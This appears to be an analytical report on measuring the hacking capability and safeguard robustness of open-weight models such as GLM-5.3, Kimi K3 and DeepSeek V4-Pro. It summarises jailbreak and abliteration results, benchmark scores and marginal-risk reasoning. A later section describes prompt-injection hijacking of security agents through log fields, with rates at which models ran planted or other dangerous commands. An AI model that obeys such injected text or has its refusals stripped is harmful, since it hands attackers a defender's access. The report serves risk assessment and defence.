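Suppose a test has two challenges, and the model solves one half the time and the other 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 25.5%. With 12 attempts at each challenge, it will almost certainly solve the easier one and has an 11% chance of solving the harder one, so pass@12 is about 56%. Getting close to 100% takes hundreds of attempts, nearly all on the harder challenge. For the same reason, pass@*k* usually rises quickly at first and then slowly.

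Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's scores on professional challenges and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75%. Because this is an extrapolation, the rough magnitude matters more than the exact number.

Whether 367 attempts is a lot depends on the target. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine can let a model fail hundreds of times in private, if they can tell which attempt worked. An intruder in a company's live network may expose themselves with each failure. If each attempt had a 1% chance of alerting the security team, 367 attempts would have a 97.5% chance of alerting it at least once. Wallace and colleagues draw the same distinction but don't quantify it. A high pass@*k* is therefore most worrying for defenders when the model is used for vulnerability research, and good detection makes it less useful for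 attacks on live systems.

Scores are hard to compare unless the number of attempts is known. A model that needs fifty tries to complete a scenario is much less capable than one that needs two, but both can be reported as completing it "at least once".

### GLM-5.3 and the cyber results of 2026

Even for open-weight models, the 2025 assessment by Wallace and colleagues is out of date. They wrote that the best models were still well below expert attackers and struggled to carry out complex operations from start to finish. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has since run the unaltered official release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios in simulated networks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, working through several machines and repairing its own scripts, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way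 to correct answers* (2026). By contrast, gpt-oss completed none of OpenAI's cyber ranges, even after training designed to make it a better attacker, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the tests differ.

Z.ai had done much of that training itself. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 therefore gets the capability training that OpenAI's imagined attacker had to pay for, and at most has to get past the model's refusals.

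Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, tested how hard it is to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the results by technique. GLM-5.3 refused a direct malicious request, but complied 64% of the time when the researchers presented the request as an authorised security exercise. Interfering with its reasoning text raised this to 92%, and an abliterated copy complied in every case.

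Abliteration also lowered the model's refusal rates on standard benchmarks. The model had refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but afterwards it refused about 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, according to ITmedia, a Japanese technology publication. The altered copy did as well as the original on tests of scientific ability and lost only a few percent on some of the cyber tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, the official release had refused about as often as Anthropic's own models, so someone who tested only the released versions would have rated them about equally safe on this measure.

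The alteration took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400. ITmedia reports that the altered model was GLM-5.3, while Tom's Hardware reports that it was a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. If Tom's Hardware is right, altering the full model may well have cost more. But even several times $4,400 would be far below the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker, which was at least 200 times the reported cost.

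Fasano and colleagues found that the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. This comparison helps someone choosing between the two products, but nobody outside Anthropic can alter Claude's weights. It therefore shows the protection that comes from keeping weights private, not that Anthropic's refusal training would survive tampering any better.

### Exploits beside Claude Mythos Preview

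Anthropic compared GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits with that of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, the set of tasks on Chrome's JavaScript engine that CAISI also used, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference of 1.5 percentage points is smaller than its standard error, which is about 2.3 points if the attempts were independent, so the test doesn't show that either model is better. On an internal Anthropic benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

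Tests that use known vulnerabilities may overstate the ability of a model that has already seen the code. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and found that code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that remembers the original code can spot the change without really analysing the program, even when it has no internet access.

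The results of Anthropic's tests with human researchers are harder to explain by memorization, because some of the flaws were previously unknown. In one session, GLM-5.3 found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that let a malicious web page read files on the visitor's computer. Kumari reports that this took less than an hour of a person's attention over a day. In another session, GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known flaws to combine them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human work, eight hours of model work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are individual successes by skilled researchers, so they don't show how often a less experienced person would succeed.

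Mythos Preview was about five months old, so matching it doesn't mean matching the best closed models. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 much further behind the newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, give ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, although nobody had independently verified them. These scores must be calculated differently from Anthropic's count, since 50 out of 410 is only 12%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, gaining considerably more from the extra four hours.

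Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results because it sells closed models that compete with cheaper open-weight ones. Tom's Hardware suggests, in what it calls speculation, that closed developers are turning against open weights because they are losing business. This interest is a good reason to check the safeguard tests, which depend heavily on Anthropic's choice of scenarios. The capability findings have more outside support. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far, and Irregular said its own result was the strongest it had recorded for an open-weight model.

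### Measuring the gap between the two versions

A worst-case test gives a score for the altered model, but a developer may also want to know how much the safeguards were holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software in July 2025 for measuring this. They define a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable answers to harmful requests, and estimate it as

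effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is measured on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 mostly harmless multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The compliance rate is measured on openly harmful questions, 516 of which are about cyber attacks. The safety gap is the estimate with the safeguards removed minus the estimate with them intact.

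Suppose a model answers 70% of the knowledge questions correctly and complies with 10% of the harmful ones. Multiplying the two rates gives an effective dangerous capability of 7%. If a tampered copy answers 68% correctly and complies with 95%, the estimate rises by 58 points to about 65%, even though the tampering added no knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues applied this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The gap between what a model does with its safeguards and what it can do without them was wider in larger models. Larger models have more hazardous knowledge, so at the same refusal rate, removing the safeguards exposes more of it.

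The estimate is crude. A model that guesses at random will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, and if it also complies with every request, its effective dangerous capability comes out at 25%. Multiplying the two scores also assumes that the model is as accurate on the requests it would otherwise refuse as on the harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues chose this method because they knew of no benchmark of realistic dangerous requests with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

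The method also involves no tools. Evaluators could adapt it by replacing the knowledge questions with tasks that the model completes as an agent, but for hacking the result could be misleading. GLM-5.2 never refused the ExploitBench tasks, and gpt-oss never refused OpenAI's cyber tests. If a model already complies every time, removing its refusals can't raise the compliance rate, so the measured gap will be close to zero. That would mean only that the safeguards had no effect on those tasks. A small gap is reassuring only if the altered model also has little dangerous capability.

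Earlier research cited by Dombrowski and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. A security team that fine-tunes a model on its own incident reports could therefore end up with weaker safeguards than the developer advertised, and wouldn't notice unless it repeated the refusal tests afterwards.

Some researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive tampering. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering require more resources. Dombrowski and colleagues point to earlier work in which small changes to the training settings defeated safeguards that were supposed to be tamper-resistant. A claim that a safeguard resists tampering is therefore only as strong as the range of attacks it was tested against. Reporting how much data and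 computing time it takes to break the safeguard would be more informative than reporting a pass or fail.

### Filtering the training data when the model can search

Keeping hazardous material out of the training data seems more durable, because suppressing a model's refusals can't recover knowledge it never learned. The evidence is mixed, though. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity content from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general abilities but didn't have its biology data reduced in the same way. After they trained both models not to refuse, the two did about equally well on biology, so the reduction seems to have had little effect.

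Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering substantially reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and suggest that the details of the filter matter. One of these filters used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents. Filtering has worked less well for niche scientific topics.

A browser can also let a model read documents that were filtered out of its training data. The model then needs only enough general biology to find, understand and apply them. OpenAI gave its altered model a browser because it had found in earlier work that browsing substantially improved results on tests of biological risk.

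Search can't replace everything, though, because some laboratory skill is never written down. One of OpenAI's benchmarks uses protocols that experts carried out themselves and that aren't available online. A model with no training in a field might also fail to notice that a source is wrong or leaves out a step. It's unclear how much protection this provides, and the comparison with o4-mini can't settle it because the two models differ in more than their biology data. A better experiment would train the same model with and without the filter, tamper with both copies, and test each with and without a browser. If the filtered copy caught up once it could search, the filter would protect mainly against people who run the model offline.

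Filtering looks even less promising for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. The code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory in Irregular's tests was ordinary open-source software. No filter for dangerous content would remove such code, and a model without it would program poorly and be of little use to defenders.

### Rare attackers and shared copies

Worst-case tests may exaggerate the danger, because very few people have the money and skill of OpenAI's imagined attacker. Tom's Hardware makes a similar objection about GLM-5.3, noting that even running the full model takes about eight high-end Nvidia processors. It estimates that generating 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422 at rental prices of about $30 an hour. On this view, the threat from an altered GLM-5.3 comes more from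 states and well-funded groups than from individuals working from home.

But only one person has to alter the model. Several developers had published modified versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its launch, Kumari reports, so most attackers will never pay the $4,400. Casper and colleagues describe a precedent in image generation, where altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Most users of those models presumably didn't make the changes themselves.

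Everyone still has to pay to run the model, so sharing doesn't fully answer the objection. But the $8,422 figure is for processors producing a single stream of 100 tokens a second. A shared server handles many users at once and costs each of them much less, which is probably partly why the exploit built with GLM-5.3-Flash cost only $20.40. A criminal who can't afford the hardware could rent access to an altered copy from someone who can, and smaller models need less hardware.

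The argument from sharing is strong for copies that have only had their refusals removed, because these are cheap to make and people already give them away. It is weaker for a copy with expensive extra training in hacking, because a state or criminal group that had spent millions of dollars on one would have good reasons not to share it. But Wallace and colleagues note that training a model for legitimate cybersecurity work can also produce dangerous capabilities as a by-product. A company that did such training to help defenders might well publish the weights.

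## How much an open-weight release adds to existing risk

A worst-case test doesn't show how much of the harm an attacker could already do without the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes marginal risk as the degree to which a model raises risk beyond what is already within reach, and notes that results are hard to interpret unless people agree on the baseline. Without the new model, an attacker might use an older open-weight model, a closed model, or ordinary hacking tools and their own skill.

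### One release, three baselines

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much the baseline matters. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated it together with CAISI. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten runs.

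GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model a month earlier, reached step 11 on average. The four publicly released models that had already completed the range were all closed. Kimi K3 therefore added substantially to what open-weight models could do.

The most capable US closed models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best two completed the range in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI tested these models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which most attackers can't do. Kimi K3 added nothing new by this comparison, which overstates what closed models already offer an attacker and so understates what the open-weight release adds. To estimate marginal risk, evaluators would need to test the closed models as the public gets them.

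There is no baseline for what attackers can do with ordinary tools. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, so the model mainly saves an expert time, but it might make the attack possible for someone who couldn't otherwise do it. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) recommends measuring what attackers can achieve without AI and with the tools they already use.

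Zhang describes such a study in biology, a trial from March 2026 in which novices answered biosecurity questions, some with several leading AI models and some with only an internet search. The group with AI was about four times as accurate. A similar trial for hacking could have three groups: one with ordinary tools, one with those tools and the best existing open-weight model, and one with those tools and the new model. The difference between the last two groups' results would be the marginal effect of the release, at least for people like the participants.

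### Small additions that accumulate

Marginal risk can be misleading when developers release models one after another. Suppose developers publish a model's weights whenever it gets at most six steps further on the range than the best available open-weight model. This rule would have allowed the release of Kimi K3, which got six steps further than GLM-5.2. It would also allow three more gains of that size, which would take open-weight models from step 17 to the end of the attack. Each release raises the baseline for the next, so the total risk can keep rising even though no single developer adds much.

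One reply to this ratchet objection is to also use absolute thresholds, which are capability levels that trigger safeguards regardless of what other developers have released. Many companies already commit to something like this in their frontier safety policies. Zhang gives Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model as an example of a high threshold.

Marginal risk is a better guide than an absolute threshold to what a single release will change. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects few people, and defenders lose whatever they would have gained from it. An absolute threshold is more useful for judging whether open-weight models as a group have become dangerous enough to require a response. If the weights are already public, that response may have to come from governments or defenders.

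A threshold also works only if evaluators can tell when a model crosses it. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that, with current methods, it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out that a model had crossed the company's next threshold. Zhang's April 2026 survey of twelve developers' policies did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI or Z.ai, which make the open-weight models discussed here.

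### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. To measure each open-weight model's lag, AISI looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

The evaluation began with 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, web exploitation or cryptography. Eighteen are suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.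 DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't fit that summary well. On the range it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking, so it was more than seven months behind the best closed models on long attacks. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks, but the difference is a reason not to assume that a model skilled at separate tasks can complete an attack.

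GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. A better scaffold or occasional human help might fix a planning problem, but missing skill would be harder to make up for.

The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The results are therefore a poor guide to attacks on a well-defended company, but this affects the gap between open and closed models less, because both had the same advantage. AISI also made no particular effort to elicit the best performance from the open-weight models, which does affect the gap, and it expects that it slightly underestimated them.

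AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with automated protection on its machines but still no people or AI responding to the attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A configuration mistake in the range's router made the start easier than AISI had intended. All three models are closed, so it is not yet known how an open-weight model would do against even this level of defence.

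The same gap in months can mean a small or large difference in capability. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. After a jump like that, a model only four months behind can be much less capable. AISI warned that its July results didn't predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump, and GLM-5.3 soon provided some evidence.

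### How ExploitBench gives partial credit

CAISI bases much of its assessment on ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. The benchmark covers 41 browser vulnerabilities, and for each one a model can capture 16 flags by making progress towards an exploit. The early flags require the model to reach the vulnerable code and crash the program. Later flags require it to read and write memory at will, then to control the order in which the program executes instructions. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

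A model's score is the percentage of available flags it captures across all the vulnerabilities, so a model can score well without completing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% but achieved arbitrary code execution in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. An attacker who wants working exploits would care more about the code execution results than the score, although a partial exploit could still save an expert some time.

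CAISI also uses CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. CAISI reported these scores in July 2026:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | Not available | About 32%, estimated from part of the set |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

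Kimi K3 and the closed models ran without system-level safeguards. All the models kept their model-level safeguards, so the scores for the open-weight models aren't worst-case results.

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, not 21.4%. The difference is almost three times the standard error that CAISI reported, so it probably reflects a change in testing. A gap of two or three points between reports may therefore not reflect a difference in capability. Kimi K3's eight-point lead is more reliable because both scores come from the same report.

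Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is 54.4%, more than double the previous model's, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute has since also found that GLM-5.3's ability to write exploits more than doubled, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Partial credit probably explains why Z.ai's figure is so much higher than Anthropic's count of complete exploits. Counts of complete exploits also aren't always comparable. Anthropic recorded complete exploits in 14% of attempts by Mythos Preview, while UK AISI and CAISI recorded arbitrary code execution in almost half the tasks for the most capable models they tested. Those models may have been newer, or the two sets of evaluators may have used different budgets or definitions of success.

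### One scale for several tests

CAISI combines its benchmarks into a single scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model gets one number for ability and each task gets one for difficulty. CAISI assumes that the chance *p* of a model solving a task depends only on the difference between them:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

The left side is the odds of success, meaning the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing. A statistical procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On this scale, 400 more points of ability multiplies the odds by ten.

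A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, but the effect on its success rate depends on where it started. A model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1. The gain raises them to 10 to 1, so it succeeds about 91% of the time. A model that solves the task only 1% of the time would rise to about 9%.

The method can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks, because the benchmarks they share link the others together. However, it reduces every kind of hacking skill to one number. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.5 is ahead of Mythos Preview on CTF-Archive but well behind it on ExploitBench, and no single measure of ability can reproduce both results. Kimi K3's place on the scale is particularly uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

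CAISI places GLM-5.2 close to Opus 4.6, which is consistent with AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and estimated that it was about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. On the cyber capability index kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, GLM-5.3 scores level with the best closed models from 6–7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

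| Evaluator and test | Open-weight model | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 months |
| CAISI, combined scale | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

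The estimates for GLM-5.3 differ partly because the evaluators use different tests, and perhaps because they count different closed models as the frontier. CAISI's estimate fits Anthropic's exploit counts fairly well, since GLM-5.3 came out in August, four months after Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 matched much of Mythos Preview's jump in building exploits, though less clearly in carrying out whole attacks. The Straits Times reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

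### What $1,000 buys

Open-weight models may also add to risk by making attempts cheaper. At the prices that developers advertise, AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run on a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run is independent and has the same chance of success, the calculation is the same as for pass@*k*:

| Model | Runs for $1,000 | Chance of at least one success if each run has a 1% chance | Success rate per run needed for a 69% chance overall |
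|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 11 | 10% | 10% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21 | 19% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 840 | 99.98% | 0.14% |

Even if DeepSeek V4-Pro succeeded only about one-seventieth as often per run as Opus, an attacker spending the same amount of money would have the same chance of success. Comparing the models' average progress per run would not show this.

But the calculation depends heavily on the runs being independent. If a model always stalls at the same step because it lacks a necessary skill, all 840 runs will fail. Evaluators usually don't know whether that is the case. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a 2% chance of success per run or no chance at all. Its average chance is 1% per run, but its overall chance of succeeding at least once can't exceed 50%, no matter how many runs are made.

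Ten runs are too few to measure reliably how often a model can complete the attack. A model with a 1% success rate will fail all ten 90% of the time, so it will usually look the same as a model that can never succeed. Kimi K3's single success shows that it can complete the attack, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap enough that evaluators could run it hundreds of times to measure its success rate more precisely.

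Repeating an attack also helps less when failed runs can alert the target. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, and otherwise changes nothing. Even with unlimited runs, the attacker would have only a 17% chance of succeeding before being shut out. A model with a 10% chance of success per run and the same 5% chance of detection would succeed 67% of the time. Against a target with good detection, reliability matters more than price. The ranges behind AISI's figures had no penalty for alerts, so we can't tell from those figures how much detection would limit repeated attacks on a real network.

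The prices AISI quotes are also for the developers' own hosted services, although AISI itself used other providers. The cost may be quite different for an attacker who runs the weights privately.

A later test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, suggests that the difference in cost remains large. Models had to break into two simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026), a Romanian news report based on WIRED's coverage, says that a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the objectives at $2–3 per attempt. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, achieved 81% at $17–46 per attempt. In the harder scenario, which involved moving from one company's network into another's, the DeepSeek model scored 21 out of 31 and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak scored 27. The gap between them was smaller on the easier network,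 where an attacker would have less need of the DeepSeek model's help.

### Why a capability score isn't a measure of risk

Even a reliable score and an accurate price don't show how much harm a release will cause. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that risk assessment has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will happen, and estimating its consequences. A benchmark covers the first part but only some of the second, because attackers may have no reason to use a capability even if it works.

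Attackers might adopt an AI tool because it could reduce their costs, let them attack many targets at once, require less expertise than other methods, or help them evade defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many people it enables to attack who couldn't before.

Phishing is one of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main examples. Language models can write convincing scam emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. An industry group did see a sharp fall in phishing when a provider of free web domains closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited attackers, although they allow that adoption may have been slow. It's also impossible to tell from the number of attacks alone whether each had become more effective.

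Lukošiūtė and Swanda also ran a test to show how far a score and a risk assessment can diverge. They wrote 100 technical questions an attacker might ask, without stating a malicious purpose, and put them to three closed models from 2024 or earlier. The models answered 90–99% of the questions, and 33–55% of the answers were correct. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk only moderate, because such help speeds up known techniques for people who already have some technical knowledge.

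That judgement is about chat assistants and doesn't apply to the agents of 2026. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said that they would worry more about an accurate open-weight model without safety training, or a public tool that automated the stages of a ransomware attack after the initial break-in. The Last Ones tests something close to those stages. By Lukošiūtė and Swanda's criteria, DeepSeek V4-Pro's price would make it attractive to attackers who want to reduce costs and attack many targets at once. There is much less evidence on evasion, because the ranges contained nothing for a model to evade.

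One could object to Lukošiūtė and Swanda's approach on the grounds that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities attackers will adopt, so evaluators should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but reply that evaluators have limited time and must set priorities. The objection is stronger for open weights, because a developer can't recall the model once there is evidence that attackers have adopted a capability. Broad capability tests are therefore worth running before a release, provided that nobody presents the scores as estimates of harm.

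### Specifying the attacker

Many assessments refer to a "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attacker but don't define the term. Among the policies Zhang surveyed, Amazon's cyber threshold describes someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive hacking. Magic, a smaller AI company, specifies a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies mention no attacker. The choice of attacker affects how the test is run, including whether the evaluator allows five attempts or 100.

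Zhang's taxonomy asks evaluators to describe the attacker by six attributes before they start:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the domain
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- money
- time

The idea resembles the medical practice of publishing an analysis plan before a trial so that researchers can't choose their assumptions after seeing the results. The proposal comes from a master's project. Its attributes describe an attacker's resources, not their motives or targets, so an evaluator would still have to specify the hazard, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend.

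Zhang, for example, cites a category of attacker from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which one person proficient in information security has a few weeks, their own equipment and up to $10,000. Suppose this person wants to steal data from a mid-sized company with few defences. At AISI's prices, they could pay for 217 range runs with GLM-5.2, so a test with ten attempts would be too small. They would probably download a copy without refusals instead of training one. They could also take over when the model stalled at step 11 and hand the work back afterwards, so an evaluation of this attacker should let a person assist the model. It should compare the results with what the same person could do in those weeks with existing tools.

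A novice with $50 would need the same model to finish the task nearly unaided, within one or two attempts. An intelligence agency could pay for any number of runs, but it may care more about staying hidden, and it already employs people who can do most of the work. The release might therefore help the agency a little, the proficient individual a good deal, and the novice not at all until models become more reliable.

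Estimating risk from these profiles also requires knowing how many such attackers exist and which tools they use. Much of the public evidence comes from AI companies that monitor their own services. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out that attackers who switch to open-weight models become less visible to developers, which makes the work of independent analysts more important.

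## When the defender's own agent causes the harm

A company that runs an open-weight model for defence has to consider what its own agent might do, as well as what attackers might do with their copies of the model. The agent holds working credentials and can change the network. An attacker who steers it gains that access without needing a model of their own.

Most agents encounter hostile text only occasionally, but a security agent encounters it constantly because its job is to examine logs, phishing emails and malware. It can't avoid content from unknown sources, as a travel-booking agent could, without missing attacks. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that attackers choose the content of many log fields, including the username and the web address they request. A request that probes for a flaw can also carry text meant for the agent, so the attacker doesn't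 need a separate step to plant it.

### How an attacker hijacks the agent

In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in data that an agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes this as a type of indirect prompt injection and attributes it to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and outside data.

Suppose an intruder tries to log in to the remote-access server of the company in the running example. In the username field, the intruder types what looks like a note from the security team, saying that the firewall is blocking an approved testing service by mistake. The server rejects the login but records the username in its logs. Several failed attempts trigger an alert, and the agent finds the note when it searches the logs. If the model mistakes the note for a real one from the security team, its next tool call may unblock the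 intruder's address. The firewall's records will show an ordinary change made by the company's own account.

Pandey and Bhujang tested a simpler version in which GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, read logs but had no tools. Telling the model to ignore its instructions never made it label a malicious log harmless. False claims of authority, like the note in the example, succeeded 68% of the time. When the model was asked to summarise the log, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a verdict succeeded 96% of the time. The model usually left out the attack or played it down without calling the log harmless, so a filter that looked only for a "benign" label would have missed nearly all of these cases.

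Warning the model that log fields were untrusted data cut the success rate of false authority claims from 68% to 15%. The strongest of the four set-ups, which also restricted the model to fixed answers, reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%. The tests used one small, older model and synthetic logs, so the exact rates won't carry over to a current open-weight agent.

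### Planted commands in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that could act on what they read. Eight models investigated problems in cloud systems by reading logs. The logs contained planted commands, many disguised as steps from an official repair manual. The models had tools for running commands, but Shah's software intercepted the commands before they took effect. Each model faced each of the 32 attacks five times.

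| Model | Weights | Ran the planted command exactly | Ran any dangerous command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 86.2% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 53.8% | 88.1% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 52.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | Open | 33.1% | 41.2% |
| Devstral 2 123B | Open | 15.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 11.9% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 8.8% | 15.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 0% | 19.4% |

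A company choosing among the open-weight models would reduce its risk of hijacking far more by avoiding Llama 3.3 than by switching from Kimi K2.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. The hijacking rates of Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are too close to distinguish in this test. The study has a single author and used unvalidated text patterns to identify dangerous commands, but neither problem plausibly explains the gap between 12% and 86%.

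Recognising an attack didn't always stop a model from doing something dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 72% of trials and never ran the planted command, but in 19% of trials it ran a different dangerous command of its own. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, the hijacking rate fell to 30% for Llama and below 2% for the rest, but an agent with those instructions can't contain an intrusion.

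Microsoft's commercial filter caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same attacks outside the logs. Shah says the filters missed attacks in the logs because timestamps, service names and error messages make the planted text look like normal operational content. A defender should therefore test a filter on the kinds of log their company uses before relying on it.

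### HijackEval

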